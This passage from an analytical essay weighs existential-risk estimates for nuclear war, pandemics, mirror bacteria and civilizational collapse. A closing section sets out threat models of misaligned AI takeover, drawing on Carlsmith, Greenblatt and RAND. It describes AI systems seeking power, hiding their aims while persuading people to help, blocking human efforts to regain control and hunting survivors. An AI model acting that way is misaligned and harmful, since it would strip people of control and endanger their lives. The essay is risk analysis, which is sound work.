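| New Zealand | 9,569 | 9,349 | 4,000 | 4.2 million |
| Iceland | 11,660 | 10,145 | 3,486 | 214,000 |
| Vanuatu | 3,280 | 3,313 | 3,146 | 132,000 |
| Solomon Islands | 3,385 | 3,324 | 2,939 | 231,000 |
| Indonesia | 4,670 | 4,586 | 1,854 | None |
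| Philippines | 2,454 | 2,496 | 979 | None |

Boyd and Wilson updated some of these figures for the journal version, but their conclusions stayed the same. Together, the five islands that passed could feed about 120 million people, including current residents. Even if nobody else on Earth had enough to eat, that is more than the 80 million survivors in Parfit's example of a war that kills 99% of humanity.

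Australia does far better than anywhere else on food, but it's also the most likely of the five to be attacked. It has a military pact with the United States and Britain, and it hosts American-linked intelligence stations such as Pine Gap. Ord remembers that a release of declassified Russian satellite photographs included Melbourne but left out Sydney, because Sydney was still a target. Planners of the 1980s study of New Zealand assumed that a war would destroy some Australian bases, and that a nuclear explosion high above the region might knock out electronics in both countries.

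Aird agrees that an attack on New Zealand is unlikely, and that the country probably wouldn't lose its technology or suffer extreme crop losses from the cold. In *Why I'm less optimistic than Toby Ord about New Zealand*, he objects to the claim about institutions. He can easily imagine ways New Zealand might collapse, within months or over decades. The shock of billions of deaths could transform its politics. More than a billion people might try to get in, and panicking governments or starving populations elsewhere might use force. Global trade might also stop suddenly. Aird calls these quick thoughts and gives no probability for any of them.

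In a briefing for New Zealand's Public Health Communication Centre, Boyd and Wilson suggest that mass arrivals may be unlikely in a world without commercial transport, though they think New Zealand should still plan for them. Refugees or invaders could reach Australia more easily, through South-East Asia.

Their main objection to Ord is that New Zealand depends on trade. It has closed its only oil refinery and imports all its refined fuel, including diesel. Only 1.2% of its vehicles are electric, and nearly all its food travels by road. In a severe nuclear winter, the dairy products it now exports could supply 142% of its people's calories, but trucks have to collect the milk every day. The country also imports its tyres, lubricating oil, valves, fertilizer ingredients and electronics, and it often flies in foreign experts to repair essential machinery.

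For a New Zealand study that Green worked on, completed in 1987, more than 300 people and organizations assessed how a nuclear war in the Northern Hemisphere would affect their own fields. The researchers estimated that losing northern markets could immediately cut the country's employment by 40% to 50%. In a public survey for the study, 46% of respondents thought fallout would be the most serious consequence for New Zealand, while 4% chose the loss of trade. Green thinks the country has since become more vulnerable because its banking, communications and energy now depend so heavily on computers. During the Covid pandemic, supply problems emptied supermarket shelves and left drivers queuing for petrol, even though the rest of the world was still producing goods and shipping some of them.

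Boyd and Wilson warn that as fuel ran out and machines broke down, New Zealand could slide into a non-industrial state like that of the 18th century. They argue that this would also make it harder for the rest of the world to recover, since New Zealand is supposed to be one of the places best able to help. *Resilience to abrupt global catastrophic risks disrupting trade* examines growing more food in and around cities as one way to reduce the danger, since less food would have to be transported.

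Boyd and Wilson make a strong case against Ord's prediction that most technology and institutions would survive. Their case is weaker against his conclusion that civilization would survive somewhere, because the 18th-century farming society they describe would still have towns, laws and writing. Ord counts only a world with none of these as a collapse, and he told Wiblin and colleagues that it's very hard to see how nuclear war could cause that. The outcome Boyd and Wilson describe would count as a collapse under the looser definition that Open Philanthropy's researchers have used, a fall to a pre-industrial world. Anyone who accepts Boyd and Wilson's argument should therefore raise c a lot if a collapse means the loss of industry, but much less if it means the loss of farming and cities.

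Their work gives little reason to raise x. They write that there is still a small possibility of a nuclear winter leading to extinction through its combined effects on food, energy, trade, disease and conflict. But they don't describe how the last people in New Zealand, Iceland and Vanuatu would die, and the population of each country would have to die out separately. How the survivors' descendants would fare is a different question that depends on much more than food and fuel.

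### Why natural disease scores near zero

To kill everyone, a pandemic has to start, spread throughout the world, and then reach the most isolated people. Wiblin pointed out in his interview with Ord that the last step is the difficult one, because some people live in very remote places or are on submarines.

The worst pandemics in history fell far short of killing everyone. By Ord's figures, the Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of Europeans, and between 5% and 14% of the world's population, well below the range Beckstead gives. Diseases that Europeans brought to the Americas may have killed up to 90% of the people there, though it is hard to separate their effects from those of war and colonial occupation. If a pandemic killed 90% of everyone alive today, 800 million people would survive. To reduce humanity to 5,000 people, the 2022 forecasting tournament's threshold for extinction,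 a disease would have to kill all but one person in 1.6 million.

Ord also uses the length of humanity's history to limit the risk. If natural hazards had a 1% chance of causing extinction in each century, the chance that *Homo sapiens* would have lasted 2,000 centuries is about two in a billion. If the risk were 1 in 10,000 per century, the chance would be about 82%. The record therefore rules out a high natural risk, but it is consistent with both 1 in 10,000 and something much smaller. Ord's estimate of 1 in 10,000 for natural pandemics is thus closer to an upper limit than a measurement.

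People no longer live as they did for most of those 2,000 centuries, so the record may be a poor guide to the present. Ord accepts that humanity may have become more vulnerable to disease in some ways, but people now understand germs, have antibiotics, know how to quarantine the sick, and live in many more places. He can't say exactly how these changes balance out, but he thinks the risk is about the same as before.

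### Why engineered disease does not

Human history gives almost no evidence about diseases that people design, so Ord's argument from survival doesn't apply to them. Ord puts the risk at 1 in 30, far higher than the biosecurity researchers Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie did in 2017, when they called the chance of extinction from an engineered agent "extremely low" but didn't rule it out. Snyder-Beattie and Ord worked together on the calculation that puts an upper limit on natural risk, so they agree about much of the evidence.

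Ord's figure includes pandemics that leave survivors who never rebuild civilization, while Millett and Snyder-Beattie considered only extinction. But this probably doesn't explain the whole difference between their estimates. Even if nine-tenths of Ord's 1 in 30 came from permanent collapse, the remaining chance of extinction would be 1 in 300, which few people would call extremely low.

Ord's case rests on intention, since a person who designs a germ may want to kill everyone. In an interview with Wiblin and colleagues, he said that the people who most want to kill everyone have the fewest resources. States have large resources, but Koehler pointed out in the same interview that a state would try hard not to infect its own people. Ord expects the risk from small groups to grow as biotechnology gets cheaper and easier to use, because a rare person who wanted to end humanity would be more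 likely to have the means.

The best-known example of such a group is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that tried to make a biological weapon and carried out nerve agent attacks. ÓhÉigeartaigh notes that it wanted to kill all of humanity except the cult's several thousand members. Even if it had somehow succeeded, its plan would have left survivors.

People who describe engineered pandemics in detail also tend to describe collapse. ÓhÉigeartaigh summarizes 2023 work by Gopal and colleagues that sets out two scenarios, both ending with the fall of civilization. In one, the pandemic disrupts food, water, power and law enforcement.

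The disagreement is hard to resolve in public. Ord said he had to hold back "quite a lot" when writing about the worst possibilities. When somebody argues that a pandemic couldn't kill everyone and asks how it would get round a particular obstacle, he hopes nobody answers. He also thinks outsiders shouldn't simply trust people who claim to have seen frightening things, and he called this a real problem for the field.

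The philosopher David Thorstad has argued that defenders of estimates as high as Ord's have published too little evidence for them. The need for secrecy may explain this, but it doesn't support the estimates. If researchers have good reason to withhold evidence, an outsider would see equally little of it whether the true risk was 1 in 30 or 1 in 3,000. It's reasonable to put the risk from engineered pandemics well above the risk from natural ones, since someone might cause an engineered pandemic on purpose and humanity's long record of survival offers no reassurance against that. It's much harder to justify the figure of 1 in 30, or to say how much of that risk would leave survivors.

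### Mirror bacteria

In 2024, a group of leading biologists called for a halt to research that aims to create mirror bacteria. Many biological molecules could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right gloves, but all known life is built from the same set. A mirror bacterium would be a synthetic organism built from the opposite set. According to ÓhÉigeartaigh, the group thought such organisms would probably resist the predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check and get past the immune systems of humans, animals and plants. The biologists warned of widespread lethal infection and a risk "of unprecedented scope and scale".

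The usual reasons for expecting survivors don't apply to a microbe that nothing preys on. In ordinary pandemics, many people's immune systems eventually defeat the infection, and isolated communities can wait until the outbreak ends, just as people in the Southern Hemisphere might wait for the smoke of a nuclear war to clear. But this microbe might never go away, so people in a refuge might have nowhere safe to return to. If it also killed crops and livestock, they could starve without being infected.

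A recoverable collapse is therefore much less likely here than after nuclear war or an influenza pandemic. If the biologists are right, the more likely outcomes are extinction or a collapse in which the survivors could never safely leave their refuges.

Ord's reassurance that germs altered in laboratory research stay close to the wild strains doesn't apply to an organism unlike anything in nature. An accident might also be enough to kill everyone, even if nobody intended it.

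The warning is a prediction about organisms that are still hypothetical, and ÓhÉigeartaigh doesn't estimate how likely the disaster is. If scientists stop the research, as the group asked, its probability could be very small. But if it happened, the chance that it would destroy humanity's potential could be close to 100%, compared with Ord's estimate of 2% for a full-scale nuclear war.

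## Whether survivors of a collapse would rebuild

A nuclear war or an ordinary pandemic would probably leave survivors, so its entry in a risk budget depends mostly on what happens to them afterwards. They might die out within a few decades, leave descendants who live permanently without industry, or rebuild. In the formula for a hazard's row, r is the chance that they rebuild, and 1 − r is the combined chance of the other two outcomes.

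Survivors could die out within a generation if they lacked food, shelter or enough people to raise children. If they survived but their descendants never regained industry, humanity would still eventually die out. Judging whether industry would return takes different evidence, because a permanent loss would require something to hold back every group of descendants for hundreds of thousands of years.

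According to 80,000 Hours' *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all*, very few people have spent serious time on how humanity would recover from a collapse, and Rodriguez may have spent the most.

### Rodriguez's three cases

Rodriguez (2020), in *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction*, asked whether the survivors of a collapse would die out within about a generation. She defined collapse as nearly all the world's critical systems, such as industrial farming, power, transport and government, failing together for more than six months. This is much milder than Ord's world without civilization. She considered three catastrophes without estimating how likely they were.

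| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of people killed at the start | 50% | 90% | 99.99% |
| Damage to infrastructure | None | Major | Extensive |
| Change in climate | None | Severe cooling | Temporary change, such as a harsher nuclear winter |
| Example | Moderate pandemic | Large nuclear war | War with nuclear and biological weapons |
| Survivors at the start | 4 billion | 800 million | 800,000 |
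| People she expects to live through the aftermath | Millions to hundreds of millions | Hundreds of thousands to hundreds of millions | Tens to hundreds of thousands |
| Extinction within a generation | "Exceedingly unlikely" | "Very unlikely" | "Fairly unlikely" |

She writes "fairly likely" in one sentence of her discussion of Case 3, but this contradicts both her summary and her final verdict and looks like a slip. She also doubts that Case 1 would cause civilization to collapse everywhere, and included it mainly as a baseline.

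In all three cases, the survivors first live on what is left in shops, warehouses and grain stores. Rodriguez calls this the grace period, a term she takes from *The Knowledge*, Lewis Dartnell's guide to rebuilding technology from scratch. She estimates that the leftover supplies would keep billions of people alive for only several months to a year. She therefore expects violent competition until the population falls to what the supplies and the land can support, perhaps hundreds of millions. The supplies might last them up to a decade or more, which would give them time to learn to farm, fish or hunt. Between one and two billion people probably already live by subsistence farming.

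Rodriguez considered European explorers who starved in places where local people did well. The Franklin expedition lost more than 100 men in the Arctic because they didn't know how the Inuit hunted. She checked a popular survival handbook for the knowledge that such expeditions had lacked and found nearly all of it. Survivors would also have knives, lighters and tarpaulins. Still, using a technique to get through a winter is much harder than finding it in a book.

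Rodriguez estimates that repopulating the Earth would take only 100 to 1,000 people, if there are enough of both sexes. She notes that today's 10 million Ashkenazi Jews descend from about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago. If the 800,000 survivors in Case 3 were spread evenly in bands of ten, each band would need to cross an area about the size of Oxfordshire to meet another. She is more worried that bands might avoid each other for fear of infection.

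Rodriguez's main argument is that humanity would go extinct only if many separate groups all died out. If each of n groups independently has a chance q of dying out, the chance that they all do is qⁿ. If the 800,000 survivors live in 800 groups of 1,000, and each group has a 99% chance of dying out, the chance of extinction is 0.99⁸⁰⁰, or about 1 in 3,000. With 80 groups of 10,000 and the same 99% chance for each, it would be 45%. But Rodriguez thinks even 90% is pessimistic for a group that size, and at 90% the chance of extinction is about 1 in 5,000.

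This works only if the groups fail independently, as Rodriguez acknowledges. If a single event had a 5% chance of killing every group, the chance of extinction would be at least 5% no matter how many groups there were. Droughts and local epidemics wouldn't reach every group, but mirror bacteria might, and so might a single disaster if all the survivors had gathered in one part of Australia.

Rodriguez thinks extinction becomes more likely than not at some point as the number of survivors falls from 80,000 to 8,000. She calls the analysis a first step, and reports spending five to ten hours on whether people could live without modern food and water systems and about an hour on whether the survivors in Case 3 could withstand natural disasters. Her arithmetic about groups of survivors is more convincing than her estimate of where that threshold lies.

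### One analysis cited for two questions

Rodriguez wrote that she was not assessing the chance of indefinite technological stagnation or of an unrecoverable dystopia. She also excluded second catastrophes and centuries of stagnation that end in extinction. Other writers cite her as if she had covered these outcomes. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) define irrecoverable collapse to include both extinction and a future in which no later civilization ever rebuilds. They call this extremely unlikely and cite Rodriguez's 2020 analysis.

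Her analysis supports that claim about extinction for a catastrophe like Case 1, and less firmly for Case 2. Her verdict for Case 3, "fairly unlikely", is much weaker than "extremely low". Her analysis gives no support to the claim about never rebuilding, because all three verdicts would be correct even if every group of survivors lived as foragers for 100,000 years, in which case r would be zero.

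She dealt with rebuilding in a separate draft, *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would cause technological stagnation?*, which she wrote in 2019 and 2020 and posted in October 2022. She warned that parts of it were probably substantially wrong, and said she had come to think stagnation somewhat more likely than the draft suggests.

### What the survivors would start with

In a chapter of *What We Owe the Future* (2022), summarized by the video series A Happier World, Will MacAskill argues that what a catastrophe left behind would help survivors rebuild. If 99% of people died, the 80 million left would be about as many as lived in 2500 BC, but they would have machines to take apart, buildings, written knowledge, and probably some engineers and chemists. The summary concludes that humanity would probably recover, though it might take centuries.

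Rodriguez's draft, which draws heavily on Dartnell, considers the technologies one at a time. Seed vaults hold the older crop varieties that survivors would need if farming had lapsed. With crop rotation, manure and simple tools, one farm worker could support five other people, about as many as after the British agricultural revolution. Survivors could at first use scrap metal instead of smelting ore. The first precise screw threads took 200 to 300 years of gradual improvement, but survivors could use a scavenged lead screw to cut new ones. During the Bosnian War, civilians built floating generators from car alternators.

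Survivors would also have plenty of books. Rodriguez counts about 2.6 million libraries worldwide, some 80,000 of them in countries that have very dry regions and would be unlikely to take part in a nuclear war. Books in those regions could last for centuries.

Examples and instructions aren't always enough to preserve a skill, though. Europeans mostly lost the ability to build in concrete until 1824, even though the Pantheon was still standing. People on the Torres Islands of Vanuatu lost the ability to build seaworthy canoes and were stuck there for generations. Small populations are especially likely to lose skills, because most pupils end up a little worse than their teacher and a small group produces few pupils who do better. *W-Risk and the Technological Wavefront (Nell Watson)* warns that much present knowledge exists only in people's memories or on media that survivors couldn't read,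 and recommends stockpiling documentation for several generations of technology so that people could step back to an older one.

### How long rebuilding might take

Farming began independently in several regions after the last ice age, so Rodriguez expects it to return within years wherever the climate allows. The return of industry is harder to predict because industrialization began only once, in Britain, and then spread. She assumes that the chance of an industrial revolution is the same in every year after farming begins. The average wait is about 10,000 years on her main assumption and about 90,000 years on a pessimistic one, in which Britain industrialized unusually early.

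She then estimates how much faster the survivors' descendants would be than the first farmers.

| What differs the second time | Effect on the speed of recovery |
|---|---|
| Fewer natural resources, but leftover goods | 0.5 to 1.5 times |
| Knowledge in books and memory | 1.1 to 2 times |
| Faster population growth | 1.1 to 3 times |
| Surviving institutions, norms and values | 5 to 10 times |
| Possible aversion to technology | 0.9 to 1 times |
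| All of them multiplied together | About 3 to 90 times |

This reduces the average wait to 100 to 3,700 years on her main assumption and 1,000 to 33,000 years on the pessimistic one. Most of the speed-up comes from institutions, the factor she calls very speculative. Without that factor, the multiplier is about 0.5 to 9, and the average wait on her main assumption is roughly 1,100 to 18,000 years.

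Next she asks whether a natural disaster would kill everyone first. If T is the average wait in years and e is the yearly chance of natural extinction, the chance that industry comes first is

1 / (1 + T × e)

This expression reproduces her results, which the table gives for two values of e. The values are upper limits from the study of natural risk that Ord worked on. The lower is based on the genus *Homo* and the higher on the shorter record of *Homo sapiens*.

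| Assumption about the wait | e = 1 in 870,000 | e = 1 in 14,000 |
|---|---|---|
| As long as the first time, about 300,000 years | 74% | 4.5% |
| Farming returns at once, then 10,000 years | 99% | 58% |
| Main assumption, with the speed-up | 99.6–99.99% | 81–99% |
| Pessimistic assumption, with the speed-up | 97–99.9% | 32–93% |

Rodriguez's headline range, 97% to 99.99%, uses the lower value of e. That is probably the better choice, because the study found that the true rate is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000. But both values are for a species spread over several continents in large numbers, and a few thousand people in one region might be easier to wipe out.

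A bigger weakness is that the expression assumes industry will eventually return if people live long enough. If there is a 10% chance of a permanent obstacle, r can't exceed 90%, however short the wait would otherwise be and however safe the survivors are from asteroids. Ord found estimates of the chance of recovery as far apart as 10% and 99.9%. People who agree about natural extinction can differ that widely only if they disagree about permanent obstacles or about what counts as recovery.

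### Fuel, climate and repeated collapse

The obstacle people mention most often is the depletion of fossil fuels. Survivors would need a lot of heat to make steel, bricks and cement, and miners have already taken much of the most accessible coal. According to A Happier World's summary of MacAskill, easily accessible coal is disappearing quickly, and a population of 80 million would have an "incredibly hard time industrializing" without it. The summary gives this as an extra reason to close coal plants.

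Rodriguez is less worried about energy supplies. One American surface mine, North Antelope Rochelle, produced about 100 million tons of coal in 2018, twice Britain's output in 1850. Survivors could also turn wood into charcoal, which burns hotter than coal. Researchers who fitted a generator to a traditional windmill got more than 50,000 kilowatt-hours a year from it, more than the average European's total energy use.

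The mine's output is evidence that reachable coal still exists, but it depends on modern machinery, so it doesn't show that survivors could dig coal as fast. According to the summary, MacAskill is mainly concerned about a collapse that comes after people have burned more of what is left. Rodriguez agrees that fuel might run short if civilization fell many times, since each recovery would use up more of it. That would be a reason to take Bostrom's recurrent collapse scenario more seriously than he did.

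Climate changed Rodriguez's mind most. Extreme warming could make farming much harder than it was for the first farmers, and temperatures might not return to present levels for hundreds of thousands of years. If farming depends on a mild, stable climate, as evidence from the end of the last ice age suggests, extreme warming would hold back every group of survivors at once. A nuclear winter wouldn't do this because it would end after a decade or so.

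Deliberate rejection of technology by survivors of a man-made catastrophe is a less likely obstacle to rebuilding. Rodriguez points out that every group would have to keep rejecting it indefinitely, and that enforcing this worldwide would take advanced technology.

### Beckstead and the missing precedent

Beckstead's sapling comparison rests on the claim that nobody understands why progress sped up in recent centuries. He asked historians whether the speed-up was inevitable. David Christian thought that a species able to pass knowledge between many people and across generations would almost certainly come to use fossil fuels. He noted that Afro-Eurasia, the Americas, Australasia and the Pacific had little contact with each other but developed along similar lines at different speeds. He added that many historians would disagree.

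The economic historian Joel Mokyr thought the Industrial Revolution needed an unusual scientific culture that had grown up in Europe, in which people experimented, questioned authority, looked for laws of nature and wanted to put discoveries to practical use. Without that culture, he argued, no other country would have developed computers, antibiotics or nuclear reactors.

Survivors mostly need time if Christian is right, but if Mokyr is right they also need a particular culture that might not appear again. Beckstead didn't try to settle this. He thought recovery was likely, but concluded that nobody has grounds to be confident that a great catastrophe would only "set back the clock".

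He also described ways recovery might fail. Science depends on experienced researchers who teach students things that aren't in books, and most of these researchers work in a fairly small number of places. A catastrophe that hit those places hardest might stall science for decades, or end the institutions that support it. During a long stall, people might burn the remaining fossil fuel, another disaster might strike, or an authoritarian regime might take over and later use technology to make its power permanent.

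People have suggested to Beckstead that a catastrophe could have benefits, by frightening survivors into preparing for worse ones or by giving society longer to mature before it develops dangerous technology. He doubts that these benefits outweigh the harm. The 1918 influenza led people to take pandemics more seriously, but it didn't lead them to take nuclear weapons more seriously. A disaster that delayed technology might delay social progress just as much. He says his conclusion is a judgment and gives no calculation for it.

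His argument is about catastrophes that kill hundreds of millions of people, which is far short of a worldwide collapse. Uncertainty about recovery should be greater after a collapse, since survivors would have less to rebuild with.

### What past collapses can show

Societies have collapsed many times. The Mycenaean and Hittite civilizations fell between about 1200 and 1150 BC. The city of Rome, once home to a million people, didn't regain its peak population until the 1930s, some 1,400 years after the western empire fell. Hiroshima regained its earlier population within a decade of the atomic bombing, but it had help from the rest of Japan and the world.

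Historical collapses provide fairly good evidence that recovery can be slow, and some evidence that a collapse can interrupt early industrial growth. In China under the Northern Song dynasty (960–1127), registered households nearly tripled in 120 years, iron production rose sharply and people used water power to make textiles. Some historians see this as the start of an industrial revolution, which stalled when the Song dynasty fell in the 13th century. Britain's industrial revolution began five centuries later. Other historians think that neither China nor Rome was ever close to one, because they lacked the colonies, cheap energy or culture of innovation that Britain had.

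The Black Death is often cited as a case in which survivors did better. A reader of Beckstead's essay pointed out that the plague raised wages in Western Europe and weakened serfdom. Beckstead replied that it happened too early to show what would happen to a society in the middle of rapid progress. The gains may not have lasted. Rodriguez cites the economic historian Gregory Clark, who found that they disappeared within a century.

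None of these events was worldwide. Other societies kept farming, trading and writing, and their knowledge could spread back. Butterick, in *The collapse of complex societies*, reports the anthropologist Joseph Tainter's point that interdependent complex societies now cover the planet. If they all fell together, there would be no outside society left to learn from, except perhaps in a place like New Zealand. But survivors would have printed books and a good understanding of germs, which the Romans lacked. The first difference would make rebuilding harder and the second would make it easier, and history gives no way to weigh one against the other.

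### What has to come back, and by when

The odds of recovery also depend on what "recovery" means. *Modelling the odds of recovery from civilizational collapse*, a research proposal, calls the likelihood of recovery "underspecified" and suggests estimating separately whether economic output, political institutions and values would return.

The easiest test of recovery is the return of farming and cities, which is what Ord means by civilization. Rodriguez expects survivors to be farming again within years. A world that stayed at an 18th-century level forever would pass this test, but Bostrom would class it as permanent stagnation, and it would lose most of the future that makes Ord care about collapse.

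A return to industry is harder, and its probability depends heavily on the deadline. If the yearly chance is constant, as Rodriguez assumes, the probability that industry returns within 1,000 years is 1 − e^(−1000/T), where this e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. The table compares this with the chance that industry returns at any time before natural extinction, using the lower extinction rate.

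| Average wait (T) | Industry before natural extinction | Industry within 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 110 years | 99.99% | 99.99% |
| 1,000 years | 99.9% | 63% |
| 3,300 years | 99.6% | 26% |
| 30,000 years | 97% | 3% |

The invented hazard described earlier has a 10% chance of occurring and then a 20% chance of ending civilization. With an average wait of 3,300 years and no deadline, it contributes about 1 in 13,000 to existential risk. Adding a deadline of 1,000 years raises that to about 1 in 70, even though the hazard and the survivors are the same.

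A 1,000-year deadline for recovery is hard to defend if the concern is humanity's long-term potential, because the main harm in recovering later would be the extra time in which something else could go wrong. The deadline makes more sense if the concern is the people in the forty or so generations who would live through that period, many of them hungry and ill.

The hardest test to apply is whether comparable values and institutions would return. In *Why I'm less optimistic than Toby Ord about New Zealand*, Aird thought the chance of economic and technological recovery was probably more than 50%, but found it much harder to say what morals and political systems would come back with it. He wasn't sure that the spread of democracy or the abolition of slavery had been inevitable, or that either would happen again after a collapse.

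Haydn Belfield wrote a chapter on recovery for *How Worlds Collapse* (2023). In a comment on A Happier World's script, he summed up the chapter by saying that extinction after a collapse and unrecoverable collapse are both unlikely, though nobody can rule them out. He thought it more important to ask which ethical and political systems would dominate the recovered world, since they might be much worse for humanity's later progress than today's.

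If survivors rebuilt industry under a world regime that kept slaves and that nobody could ever overthrow, a budget based only on industry would count this as a recovery, although the result was an unrecoverable dystopia. The risk of this outcome belongs in k, the extra risk that remains after a recovery, but neither Aird nor Belfield gives a figure for it. Rodriguez expects a fast recovery because she thinks institutions and religions often outlast tools by centuries. If she is right about that, bad institutions and religions would last as well.

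## Whether misaligned AI would leave survivors, and whether they could regain control

After a nuclear war or a pandemic, the survivors would face cold, hunger and the loss of skills, but the disaster itself would end. If misaligned AI took control of the world, the survivors would still be living with the systems that had taken it. Those systems could detect and block attempts to regain control, and they wouldn't die of old age. This is the main argument for treating AI as a different kind of hazard from war and disease, and it applies even to a takeover that kills nobody.

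### What a lasting takeover requires

Carlsmith (2021) argues in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* that a power-seeking AI system would be harder to deal with than an ordinary accident because it would work against the people trying to contain it, and might be better at planning than they are. He compares it with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but does not try to spread or to escape the people cleaning it up.

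Carlsmith's report for Open Philanthropy sets out a chain of six claims about the period up to 2070. The first three are that people will become able to build AI systems that make plans, understand how power works and outperform the best humans at things like science, strategy or persuasion; that they will have strong incentives to do so; and that systems that never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than systems that merely look good enough to use. The other three are that some deployed systems will seek power and do more than a trillion dollars of damage, that this will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power, and that this loss will be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith put the chance that all six are true at about 5% in 2021, and raised it to more than 10% a year later.

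The claim that people would lose power permanently depends on four further premises, each with its own assumptions.

- The systems go on seeking power after they have won it. This assumes that they have long-term goals that power serves, and that nothing else they value weighs heavily against ruling over people.
- They can keep going without people. This assumes that machines can run and repair power stations, chip factories and data centres.
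- People can't organize a successful recovery. This assumes that the systems can detect attempts and stay ahead of anything people invent.
- Nothing else returns control to people. This assumes that no rival AI system, technical breakdown or change in the systems' own goals would do so.

All four premises could be true whether everyone died or everyone lived. In the formula for a hazard's row, a takeover that kills everyone belongs in x, and a permanent takeover with survivors belongs in d. Both count in full towards an estimate like Ord's. If any premise is false, though, a takeover with survivors might be reversible, and the number of survivors would then matter a great deal.

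### Whether a takeover would kill everyone

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think a misaligned AI would leave no survivors, a view reflected in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In an online essay, *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that an AI truly indifferent to humanity and other sentient life would destroy all of it, even if it hated no one.

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt expects that everyone would die if AI systems had effectively all the power and no reason to keep people alive, probably as a by-product of industrial expansion. The systems might boil the oceans or take apart the biosphere for energy and materials. But he finds it implausible that a takeover would almost certainly kill everyone, because AI systems would need only a tiny amount of concern for people to avoid this.

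Greenblatt argues that keeping people alive would probably slow the AI systems' expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. AI systems that went on to use the resources of space would lose well under a billionth of what they could eventually have. For comparison, a billionth of the world economy's current annual output is about $100,000. He thinks that preserving the Earth's environment would take more resources than keeping people alive in shelters, but probably still less than a billionth of the total.

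Misaligned AI systems might spare people because training left them with some preference for human survival, or because someone else, such as aliens they met later, offered them something in return. Greenblatt thinks there is about an 85% chance that they would have some weak motivation of this sort.

A weak motivation to protect people might still not be enough. The systems could be so impatient that even a month's delay mattered to them. Several of them could be racing each other to expand, and any that stopped to protect people would fall behind. Or they might never get round to it, as human organizations often fail to do things that would take little effort but matter very little to them. Greenblatt puts the chance of such failures at about 20%, which leaves about a 70% chance that a weak motivation exists and suffices. He then allows for stronger motivations and for systems that don't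 want to expand quickly.

The table gives his estimates for what would happen after a takeover.

| Cause of death | Wider toll | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% chance that a large share of people die | 15% |
| AI systems that want to kill people or drastically alter them | 8% chance of many deaths | 4% |
| The takeover itself, including failed attempts | 25% of people die on average, if expansion hasn't already killed everyone | 5% |
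| All causes | About half of people die on average | About 25% |

Greenblatt describes these as low-effort notes on a very speculative topic. The result depends heavily on the 85% chance he gives that AI systems would care even a little. One reader who agreed with the structure of the argument put that chance at no more than 10% to 15%. At 15%, weak motivations would protect people from industrial expansion in only about 12% of takeovers, instead of 70%. Most of the difference between Greenblatt's estimate and the view that everyone dies therefore comes from one guess about the preferences of future AI systems.

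The reader gave a low number, arguing that developers would have to do many things right to give an AI system real concern for people, and that a system with that concern probably wouldn't have taken over. This is a good objection, because Greenblatt is estimating what happens after a takeover, and the systems most likely to take over are the ones that care least about people. But a system could care too little about people to leave them in charge and still care enough to spend a billionth of its resources on them.

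Greenblatt also defines death unusually. He counts people as dead if AI systems change them without their informed consent in a way they would consider about as bad as dying, for example by rewiring everyone's brain to approve of the new rulers. He doesn't count people who willingly became digital minds as dead. Extinction means that every human is dead in this sense within 300 years of the takeover. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) uses the biological meaning, under which humanity is extinct when no member of *Homo sapiens* is alive. If AI systems rewired everyone's brain in this way, humanity would be extinct by Greenblatt's definition but permanently disempowered by the biological one.

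Greenblatt doesn't think moderate disagreement about these numbers should change what people do, since he regards a takeover as terrible either way. But they matter a lot for a risk budget that counts only extinction. If Ord's 1 in 10 for AI consisted entirely of takeovers, applying Greenblatt's estimate would reduce it to 1 in 40, which is still 25 times Ord's total estimate for nuclear war.

### RAND's study of extinction by AI

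In 2025, three RAND researchers studied whether an AI system could kill everyone if it tried. One of them, the scientist Michael Vermeer, described the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The researchers began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread. They tried to disprove it by asking how AI might exploit nuclear war, disease and climate change, three hazards that people often call existential. They didn't count a worldwide collapse with survivors as extinction, and they set aside whether an AI would want to kill anyone.

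They concluded that nuclear weapons would probably not be enough to kill everyone, even if an AI system launched all of the more than 12,000 warheads in the world. The explosions couldn't reach everyone, the fires would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland. Most researchers in recent years have reached the same conclusion about nuclear wars that people start.

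The researchers considered a pandemic a plausible extinction threat. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and even a few thousand survivors might eventually repopulate the Earth. An AI system might help cause a deadlier pandemic, but the disease would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves.

Ordinary global warming wouldn't kill everyone, because people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. Enough of them could make the whole planet uninhabitable. An AI system would have to arrange their production on a large scale without international monitors stopping it.

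The hypothesis held up fairly well for nuclear weapons and less well for the other two hazards. Vermeer judged overall that extinction by AI would be very hard to bring about but not impossible, and that none of these scenarios could happen by accident. An AI system would need four things: a goal of causing extinction, control of the physical systems involved, the ability to persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and the ability to keep going without people. It would need the last because some people would survive the first attack, and it would have to follow up that attack after society had collapsed.

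That follow-up is the main difference between an AI attack and a war. Rodriguez's case for human survival after a war relies on scattered groups surviving or dying out independently, which is why the earlier example of 800 groups gave only about a 1 in 3,000 chance of extinction. If an AI system searched for survivors and raised each group's chance of dying out from 99% to 99.99%, the chance of extinction would be about 92%.

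RAND's conclusions apply only to the three hazards it studied, which don't include industrial expansion, the largest cause of extinction in Greenblatt's estimates. Deaths from industrial expansion would be a side effect, so AI could cause extinction without meeting RAND's first requirement, a goal of killing people.

RAND looked at what it would take for an AI system to kill everyone while people were still trying to stop it. A system that already controlled governments, armies and factories would have the physical control required, and as much time as it liked. An AI system might be able to take power without killing anywhere near 99.99% of humanity, because people often surrender to a much stronger opponent. The difficulty of killing everyone before a takeover is therefore weak evidence about what would happen after one.

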